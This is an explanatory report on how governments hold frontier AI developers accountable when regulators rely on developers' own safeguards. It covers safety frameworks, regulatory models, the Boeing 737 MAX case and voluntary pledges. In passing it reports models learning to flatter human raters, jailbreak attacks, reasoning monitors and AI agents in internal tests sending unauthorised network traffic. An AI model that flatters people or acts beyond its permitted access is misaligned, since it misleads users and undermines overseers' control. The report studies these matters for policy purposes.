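# Government accountability for frontier AI developers: who is responsible for model safety when regulators rely on developers' own safeguards

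## What developers' safeguards are and what it means to answer for them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable. These models write software, answer questions in medicine and law, and operate computers with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone write malware or plan an attack, so developers use safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a model from causing harm. The developers design most of these safeguards, test them, and decide whether they are good enough. Governments largely rely on that work. Government accountability refers to the ways a state can make developers answer for it, from voluntary pledges and published safety plans to audits, fines, lawsuits and orders to stop.

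### One model, from training data to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages that overlap in practice. In the first, the developer collects text, images and code, much of it from the internet, and filters out material it does not want the model to learn from. Filtering can keep a model from acquiring some dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons. It is better at keeping out a broad field of knowledge than at preventing a narrow behaviour, and filters make mistakes when applied to this much data.

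The next stage is pre-training. Over weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it does. The result is a base model with wide knowledge. The model learns most of what to refuse afterwards, in post-training. Human raters score its answers and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer also writes its own attacks, known as jailbreaks, and trains the model to withstand them. Both techniques help, but neither is fully reliable. Raters like agreeable answers, so models learn to flatter, and a developer can train only against kinds of attack it has already seen. One public exercise collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

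The developer then builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. At this stage the developer can add filters that block harmful requests and answers, and monitors that check the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. At release it decides who gets access, sometimes starting with a small group or checking customers' identities. After release it watches for misuse, closes accounts and issues updates. Each of these safeguards has known weaknesses, so developers combine them and hope that one will catch what another misses.

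Outsiders take part in the testing, some of them through red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They often have limited access, and a red team that finds no flaws may have lacked the time or permissions to find them.

### The developer's own rulebook and report

A safety framework is a developer's public statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a set of if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model can give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time.

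Each company's safety framework sets its own risk levels and the response each one requires. In the versions compared by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, a "High" rating required OpenAI to put safeguards and security controls in place, while at Meta it meant that the company would not release the model. These frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power. The report also found no established way for others to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk was acceptable.

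A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May, is typical. Under its own policy, the company tested the model for help with chemical and biological weapons, the ability to automate AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, which means pursuing aims its makers did not intend. It concluded that the model did not go beyond the most capable one it already had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published two months later, contains similar reasoning. It compares the model with an earlier one, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk the company had judged very low. This reasoning may well be sound, but each new assessment relies partly on an earlier one by the same company, and a reader of the card cannot repeat either.

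### What a regulator can see from outside

Without the developer's help, a regulator can do roughly what a determined journalist can. It can use the public product, try to break it, read the system card, and collect user complaints and independent researchers' findings. It can also consult pages such as the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic (2026) summarises information it has selected about each model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards.

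A regulator cannot inspect the weights of a closed model, and it usually does not know what data the model was trained on, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on tests whose results the developer withheld. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could report, including test results, planned training runs, near misses, and cases where internal procedures failed or staff did not follow them. Some of this information is commercially sensitive and some would help an attacker, so the paper proposes sending parts of it only to government.

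Outsiders know least about the models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders can learn about a public product even if its developer doesn't cooperate, because customers complain and competitors examine it closely. Internal models don't get this scrutiny, and they may also be riskier. Companies keep "helpful-only" variants for research, which comply with any request, and they may let internal systems read private code or launch training runs, which no outside customer can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose such models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. This would narrow the gap, though outsiders would still depend on the developer's own description of the model.

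### Why governments rely on developers anyway

Regulators rely on developers' own safeguards partly because they lack expertise. A government body that receives a developer's safety data must be able to understand it, keep it secret, act on it lawfully and stay independent of the company. Kolt and colleagues say governments still have to develop that combination of abilities. Regulators also depend on developers for access to the models. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so no ministry or university can check a developer's claims by building a second copy. The best systems also improve from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the broad models on which today's chatbots are built.

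Some of these reasons are easier to change than others. A state can hire experts and compel access. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must hand over trial protocols before they test on people. The pace of change is harder to address through legislation, and it gives developers a lasting advantage even over a well-staffed regulator.

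Developers know more about their models than governments do, but still not enough. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer, and nobody can yet offer a robust numerical assurance that a model will avoid a given harmful behaviour. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May that AI agents in internal tests were sending unauthorised network traffic, but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. Developers also have reasons to look for problems less thoroughly than they could. Extra testing delays a release and may reduce market share, while much of the harm from a bad model falls on people who never bought it.

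Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already called self-regulation an important first step in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), but they expected it to fall short. They asked for processes to set standards, ways to give regulators visibility, and mechanisms to secure compliance.

### Three things that "responsible" can mean

The sentence "the developer is responsible for the safety of its model" can mean at least three things: that the developer has the task of making the model safe, that it must explain to somebody how it carried out that task, or that it is liable, so that it must pay or be punished when harm follows or when it breaks a rule.

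Someone can be responsible in one of these three senses without being responsible in the others. A safety engineer has the task and explains her work to a manager, but will rarely pay damages. A company may have to compensate a customer for a fault that a supplier introduced. A developer that publishes a long system card has performed a task and offered an explanation, but did not necessarily owe that explanation to anyone. People arguing publicly about AI companies often switch between these meanings, usually in ways that favour their own side, as when companies stress how seriously they take the task and critics ask who will pay damages.

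The standard account of the duty to explain comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that "accountability" had become a word nobody could be against, and he narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a professional body, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens had European institutions in mind, but his definition is based on the relation, so it applies easily to companies too.

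For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, even if none follow. That possibility separates being held to account from merely supplying information. The consequences can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister. This arrangement will matter for government bodies that can test a model but cannot issue orders.

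Transparency alone therefore does not make a company accountable. A company that voluntarily publishes a system card may inform every possible forum and still be free to ignore them all. Bad publicity can hurt the company, and Bovens counts that as a consequence, but the company still does not owe its account to a particular body that can demand a better one. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about internal records, arguing that putting a name on a record does not make anyone accountable if the record cannot change anything.

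A serious objection to using this framework for frontier AI is that accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, and some of the harms people fear from these models could not be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over an irreversible decision exists only if somebody can prevent or constrain the act beforehand. Bovens would agree that such prior control is different from accountability, which he treats as one form of control among several. But the objection is somewhat weaker when developers have to account for their decisions rather than for disasters. A regulator can question the choice to release a model, or to skip a test, long before anyone is hurt, and a company that expects the question may choose differently.

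Accountability also depends on who must answer to the forum. So many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whose it was, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation as a whole responsible, make the person at the top answer for everyone, blame every member alike, or judge each individual by his or her own contribution. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person accountable for every consequential decision. Bovens finds individual judgement the fairest, but if the forum holds the organisation to account, it does not have to work out who did what, and a regulator that knows little about the company's inner workings will often have no other choice.

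### Five questions for any arrangement

Bovens's relation yields a short set of questions that one can put to any law, pledge or audit scheme.

1. Who sets the standard? Judgement needs a yardstick. Bovens leaves it implicit, while *LAAF* (2026), a recent adaptation of his account to applications built on language models, makes the standard a separate element and holds that the relation fails without it.
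2. Who does the safety work? This identifies the actor, or the several actors among whom the work is split.
3. Who checks it? A forum that cannot obtain information or ask follow-up questions has only the actor's word.
4. Who can sanction? The body that checks and the body that can impose a consequence are often different, and the chain can break between them.
5. Who answers to the public? Regulators are actors too. In a parliamentary system officials answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters.

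For a wholly voluntary safety framework, the answer to the first three questions is mostly "the developer", and the fourth has no clear answer beyond customers, investors and the press. A law can change any one of these answers without changing the others. Under what scholars call management-based regulation, for example, the state requires a plan, but the company still writes it.

### When the developer is not the one using the model

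Suppose a hospital buys a tool that summarises patients' notes. A software firm made the tool, which uses a frontier model through a cloud service. A summary omits a drug allergy, and a doctor who trusts it prescribes the drug. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The software firm and the hospital are deployers, organisations that use someone else's model. The firm wrote the model's instructions, and the hospital decided where to use the tool and how carefully staff should check its summaries.

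Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the developer should control dangerous capabilities because it knows the model best, while the deployer should have the final say on particular actions because it knows the setting and bears the consequences. Wang writes from a company and promotes a specific control scheme for deployers, but the division is sensible. European law already partly reflects it, since Article 26 of the AI Act says that deployers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must assign human oversight, monitor use and keep logs.

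Safeguards do not always accompany a model into other companies' products. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 did better on safety measures inside Anthropic's own app than through the bare programming interface that other businesses build on, and Anthropic advises those businesses to add comparable protections. Models that do well on standard tests can also be unsafe in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which such models still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. A hospital can discover these failures only by monitoring its own use of the model, and the developer may never hear of them.

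Blame tends to fall on the doctor. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) cites the researcher Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Perhaps the doctor should have read the full notes, but if the fault lies in the model, it affects every hospital that relies on the model, and none of them can retrain it.

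## How governments share safety work with the companies they regulate

Long before AI, governments had to oversee meat packers, chemical manufacturers and aircraft makers that understood their own processes better than any visiting inspector. Regulators have tried several ways of dividing the safety work with these companies. The approaches differ mainly in how much they let the company decide.

### Who writes the rule

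*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule prescribes measures, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the company choose how to meet it. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the company to study its own risks, write procedures to control them and keep checking that the procedures work.

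American meat inspection shows why a regulator might require companies to write their own safety plans. For most of the twentieth century, government inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to analyse their own production. Each plant must identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, monitor it, and say what it will do if a reading exceeds the limit. Inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples. They do not approve the plan in advance, but a plant breaks the law if its plan falls short of the requirements or it ships contaminated food.

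The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes rules that require a particular means from rules that require a particular end, and rules about one part of a problem from rules about the whole. Another kind of rule is a broad duty to avoid harm, which Coglianese illustrates with the duty to keep a workplace "free from recognized hazards". Such a duty leaves nearly everything to the company until something goes wrong, and then a court or regulator decides whether the company did enough.

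Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company drafts rules for its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff do most of the monitoring, the regulator audits those staff, and the state can punish a breach of the company's rules as a breach of law. Licensing gives the regulator more power, because the company may not start until the regulator is satisfied. Delay costs the company money, so it has a reason to supply evidence quickly. Anderljung and colleagues raised licensing as an option for deploying frontier models, and potentially for developing them.

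| Form | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who answers when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measures | The regulator | Inspectors see whether the company took the measures | The company if it skipped one; the regulator if the measures were inadequate |
| Required outcomes | The regulator sets the result | The regulator measures the result | The company, whatever method it chose |
| Management-based regulation | The regulator says what a plan must cover; the company writes the plan | Inspectors or auditors review the plan and records | The company if it neglected the plan; possibly nobody if it followed a poor one |
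| Enforced self-regulation | The company drafts and the regulator approves | Company compliance staff, whom the regulator audits | The company for a breach; the regulator for approving weak rules |
| Licensing | The regulator sets the conditions | The regulator, before the company starts and afterwards | The company, which can lose its licence; the regulator for having granted it |

These forms often overlap. An airline needs a licence, must fit prescribed equipment and also has to manage its own risks.

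Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government should set a required outcome if it can easily measure the harm, and can prescribe specific measures if companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable. Planning rules make most sense when neither condition holds. Frontier AI seems to be such a case, since nobody can measure the probability that a model will help someone build a weapon, and training methods change every few months. California's SB 53 is a planning rule that holds large developers to safety frameworks they write themselves.

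The fit is not perfect, though, because frontier developers are few and build rather similar systems with similar chips and methods. Prescribing specific measures is difficult mostly because the field changes quickly, but some measures change more slowly than others. A rule about who may copy a model's weights could stay useful for longer than a rule about a particular safety test.

### Why a company would follow its own plan

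A company may write a plan and never carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer analyse this risk with a two-stage model. In the first stage, the company decides whether to plan, at a cost *C*, based on the payoff E(*M*) it expects from carrying the plan out. After planning, it learns the actual payoff, *M*, which can be negative, and decides whether to act. The regulator can set an expected penalty *P*₁ for not planning and *P*₂ for planning but not acting.

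If a company expects the net gain from making improvements to exceed the cost of planning them, and the improvements do turn out to pay for themselves, it will plan and act without any law. If it expects the gain to be less than the cost of planning, but the improvements would in fact pay for themselves, the state need only require it to plan, because it will then discover them. Massachusetts built its Toxics Use Reduction Act on this idea. Plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must write a reduction plan and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they need not carry it out. In one survey, about 80 per cent of them reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

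When *M* is negative, safety costs the company more than it gains, and the state also has to enforce the plan. The company then acts only if *M* is greater than −*P*₂, meaning that acting costs less than the expected penalty for doing nothing. Suppose a developer's framework calls for a delay that would cost $50 million. If the fine for skipping the delay is $1 million and the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected penalty is $500,000, so on these figures alone the developer would lose less by breaking its promise.

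When the state enforces only the plans that companies choose to make, companies have a reason to avoid planning, or to hide options that would be good for the public but expensive for themselves. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is also the hardest, where a company would neither plan nor act without pressure. For AI, this means that a law holding developers to their own frameworks also needs minimum requirements for what a framework contains, because otherwise developers can limit their legal risk by promising very little.

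Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a "regulatory pyramid" of increasing pressure on companies. The regulator starts at the base by trying to persuade the company to comply. If the company does not respond, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and at the top suspends or revokes the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Most cases should end near the base, which saves money and preserves goodwill with companies that want to comply.

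Persuasion works better when both sides know what could follow, so the sanction at the top of the pyramid affects conduct even if the regulator almost never uses it. Without a credible top sanction, a company can treat every lower penalty as a cost of business. But the regulator also needs milder sanctions. If all it can do is close the company, it is unlikely to do so over a late report, and the company knows this. A severe sanction may also be hard to impose for political or economic reasons, for example when airlines or government departments depend on the company's products.

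### Whether required planning changes conduct

The best-known test of planning laws concerns toxic chemicals. Fourteen American states adopted such laws in the 1990s, and Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, estimated the laws' effect by comparing manufacturing plants in states with and without them. She tracked changes in just over 31,000 plants' toxic releases, efforts to prevent pollution at its source, and number of chemicals reported. Plants under planning laws cut their total releases more than other plants did and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution.

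In a related chapter, Bennear estimated the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants not subject to the laws, as Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Her design accounts well for nationwide trends, which affect both groups of plants, but less well for the possibility that states that pass planning laws also put pressure on polluters in other ways.

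The plants themselves report the data on their releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether the regulators can verify the figures. A fall in reported releases is therefore good evidence of a fall in pollution only to the extent that someone could have caught a false report.

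Such an effect may fade, because a plant will probably find the cheap savings in its first plan, leaving less for the next. But several participants at the Harvard conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise expected the larger gains to come late, when a company designs its next product or rebuilds its production line.

Other evidence is mixed. At the same conference, Richard Andrews presented a survey of 3,200 factories. Those whose customers had required them to adopt environmental management systems reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills, but there was no significant difference on other measures. Jason Johnston found that a voluntary programme for metal finishers had a limited effect at best, since many of the improvements came before it began. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) likewise found little reason to credit 33/50, a voluntary federal programme, with the fall in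 its members' releases. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved under a government clean-up initiative, but Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson attributed much of the success to the accompanying enforcement.

Coglianese and Nash concluded that management-based strategies can help but are not reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. Their evidence is also hard to apply to AI. Factories release chemicals every year, so researchers can total the amounts. When a safety plan is meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened, a year without one is very little evidence that the plan works.

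### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, had certified the aircraft, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work.

American law has long let the FAA delegate safety work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing ran a unit of employees who examined designs and confirmed, on the FAA's behalf, that they met federal rules. The FAA oversaw the unit and could keep any decision for itself. Boeing paid the employees and controlled their careers.

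The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In both accidents the sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews lost control.

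Boeing first presented MCAS to the FAA as a system for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The FAA officials who set pilot training requirements did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of them. Boeing wanted to keep training short so that airlines could move their existing 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator sessions.

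The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its final report on the case in September 2020. It blamed mistaken technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. According to the committee, some of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of the result, but none reported it to the agency. The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour.

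Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had complied with the certification rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate.

The Boeing case is a clear example of Bovens's problem of many hands, because the company paid far more than any individual did. In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the case in return for about $2.5 billion. Of this, $1.77 billion compensated airlines, $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, then reached a new one worth more than $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with about $62 million. Prosecutors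 charged no FAA officials. They charged only one person, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to give the FAA a better view of delegated work. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who work on its behalf, and companies may not interfere with them. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report safety problems and requires manufacturers to run safety management systems, a form of management-based regulation.

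The FAA has since used some of the middle steps of its pyramid. In 2019, it took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. After a panel blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024, it also capped production. It returned part of the certificate work to Boeing in September 2025. A regulator that can withdraw delegated work piece by piece has more usable options than one that must either trust the company or ground its aircraft.

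### Whether aviation is a fair comparison

U.S. airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash while the FAA delegated heavily. The 737 MAX crashes show that delegation can fail badly, but not that the FAA would have done better by doing all the work itself. The agency would have needed many more engineers, and it might have accepted the same assumptions about how pilots react.

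The FAA also had agreed standards to apply. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends one of them, DO-178C, as a model for AI and says that it has not stifled innovation. DO-178C requires companies to document aviation software throughout its life so that auditors can trace how they built it. It is a good model for some purposes, but the MAX shows its limits. MCAS broadly did what Boeing had designed it to do. The worst errors lay in the design and in what Boeing assumed about pilots, and a company can document a wrong assumption carefully without noticing that it is wrong.

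Frontier AI has no equivalent of these standards, and developers still disagree about which tests matter and what result should stop a release. The FAA could also block sales of the MAX to American airlines by refusing to certify it, while few AI regulators have a comparable power before a model's release. The word "delegation" is slightly misleading for AI, because the safety work was never the government's to hand over or take back. Boeing's representatives had a legal role on behalf of the FAA, though some performed it badly, whereas a developer's safety team normally works for the developer alone.

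These differences make the Boeing case more worrying for AI. Boeing's regulator had standards, access and the power to say no, yet it missed a dangerous change to one piece of software. AI regulators that rely on developers start with less of all three. They may also learn more slowly from failure. After two similar crashes of a new aircraft, investigators looked for a common cause, and regulators could ground every MAX within days. Misuse of an AI model can go unnoticed, and once someone has published or stolen its weights, nobody can recall every copy.

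### A leash, and who holds it

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that management-based regulation is nevertheless the right main approach to AI. They compare fixed rules to guardrails along a known road, and argue that AI has too many uses, which change too fast, for such rules to suit it. If a regulator bans racial data from a model, for instance, the model may discriminate by postcode instead. They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets the technology move but keeps a person responsible for it. The company would have to identify possible harms, test for them, monitor the product in use and revise its procedures, while regulators or outside auditors inspect the work.

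Coglianese and Crum offer the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 as an example. The self-driving car that hit her detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to work out what she was or whether their paths would cross, and the safety driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. This is plausible, though a reviewer would have had to think of the problem beforehand.

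Their argument is compatible with some fixed rules. Where the right response is clear, such as giving a crisis line to a user who asks about self-harm, the law could require it. The National Academies found that regulators tend to combine planning rules with specific ones. So for AI, it is useful to ask which matters the state already understands well enough to prescribe, and the answer can change as evidence accumulates.

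Under planning rules, the company manages its own safeguards, and the regulator sees mostly what the company writes about them. These rules are attractive when outsiders cannot measure the outcome, but outsiders then also find it hardest to tell a good plan from a well-written one. Coglianese and Crum accept part of this criticism. They warn that companies may "go through the motions" without continued oversight, and say that some form of auditing is necessary. Kierans and colleagues cite research describing this problem in Japanese nuclear power before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, when organisations complied formally but overlooked knowledge they found uncomfortable.

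This objection does not defeat the case for management-based regulation, because the alternatives have the same problem. A regulator that cannot judge a developer's plan is unlikely to write a better technical rule, and it cannot enforce an outcome it cannot measure. But the objection does show that a planning law cannot make up for a weak regulator. Coglianese and Crum would supervise riskier systems more closely, with more frequent monitoring, wider disclosure of test results or even government approval of the company's plan. At that point their proposal comes close to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, and the regulator needs enough expertise to recognise a bad plan and enough power to send it back.

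## Voluntary commitments and how well they have been kept

In a voluntary commitment, or pledge, a company announces what it intends to do, sometimes at a summit or alongside a president, but remains free to change its mind. A planning law, by contrast, requires the company to have a safety plan, though it lets the company write the plan itself.

### How a pledge works

Some pledges are texts that a government asks several companies to sign, and others are policies that a company writes for itself. Because signing is optional, a government can't ask for much more than the companies will accept, and vague wording makes agreement easier. A company writing its own policy can be more precise because it knows its own models and tests, but it also chooses the standard by which others will judge it.

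Usually nobody is responsible for checking whether a company has kept its voluntary commitments. The commitments contain no penalty for breaking them, though a consumer-protection agency might treat a broken commitment as a deceptive claim.

Competition can also weaken a pledge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when one developer lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to do the same.

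Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that pledges let companies try out different safety measures, apply one approach across countries with different laws, and pursue goals other than keeping their legal risk low. But they also point out that even a sincere company may struggle with a measure that requires its suppliers or competitors to act too, and that signing a pledge can make a company look busy when it has changed nothing.

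### Washington in 2023 and Seoul in 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text. The companies promised to arrange internal and external red-teaming, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report weaknesses. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on each major model, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

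Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so they did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. Officials called the pledges a first step towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

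After the 2024 election brought a change of president, FedScoop reporters asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments. *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said yes, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Nobody formally cancelled the commitments, even after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

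The commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were more demanding on one point. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain what it would do if a model reached them, and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also had to publish a safety framework, which is the easiest part of the commitments for an outsider to check. About eighteen months later, eight of the twenty signatories had still not done so, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

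### Scoring the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the 2023 pledges. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on their wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers searched by hand and with an AI search tool, and counted only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

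Two team members separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of the pairs. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. It is hard to hold a company to a promise when two careful readers with the same evidence disagree this often about whether the company has kept it.

The average score was 53%. No company satisfied every indicator.

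| Company | Signed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 47% (37% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
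| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40% (37% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. This doesn't show that membership improves conduct, because the biggest developers have more staff to write documentation, and the first companies to sign may have chosen promises that matched what they already did. Wang and colleagues suspect something like this, since both 2023 groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence before the scoring.

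Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The two differ because the detailed table gives Palantir full marks, while the text lists it among eleven companies with zero. At least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point. The next-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models.

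The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images and received full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them. Without this commitment, the overall average falls to about 47%.

The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclosed. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company that scored zero may have done nothing or may have done the work without disclosing it. Nondisclosure is most defensible for security, because a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. But for every security indicator, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

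The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. And the scores can't show whether a company acted because of its pledge or would have done so anyway.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as success, fit each company's role, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. They praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each.

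### Scoring the frameworks

Later studies scored companies' safety frameworks rather than their conduct. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to judge how each company said it would identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. They gave low scores, but accept that this may be natural in such a young field.

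More seriously, they found that the commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. A high score on this test would mean only that a company had written a good framework, and a developer with a poor one might still behave carefully. But no one can be held to account for a promise if no evidence could show that it was broken, and lawmakers increasingly base legal duties on these documents.

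### How Anthropic changed its own promise

A company can also change a promise before it has to act on it. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which became a model for other developers' frameworks. The policy required stricter safeguards, grouped into what the company called AI Safety Levels, as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pausing a model's development and deployment if the model was about to reach the next level and adequate safeguards were not ready.

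The pledge always had an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At first the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

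Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, dropped the general pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still commits to keeping its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security that could stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following them alone.

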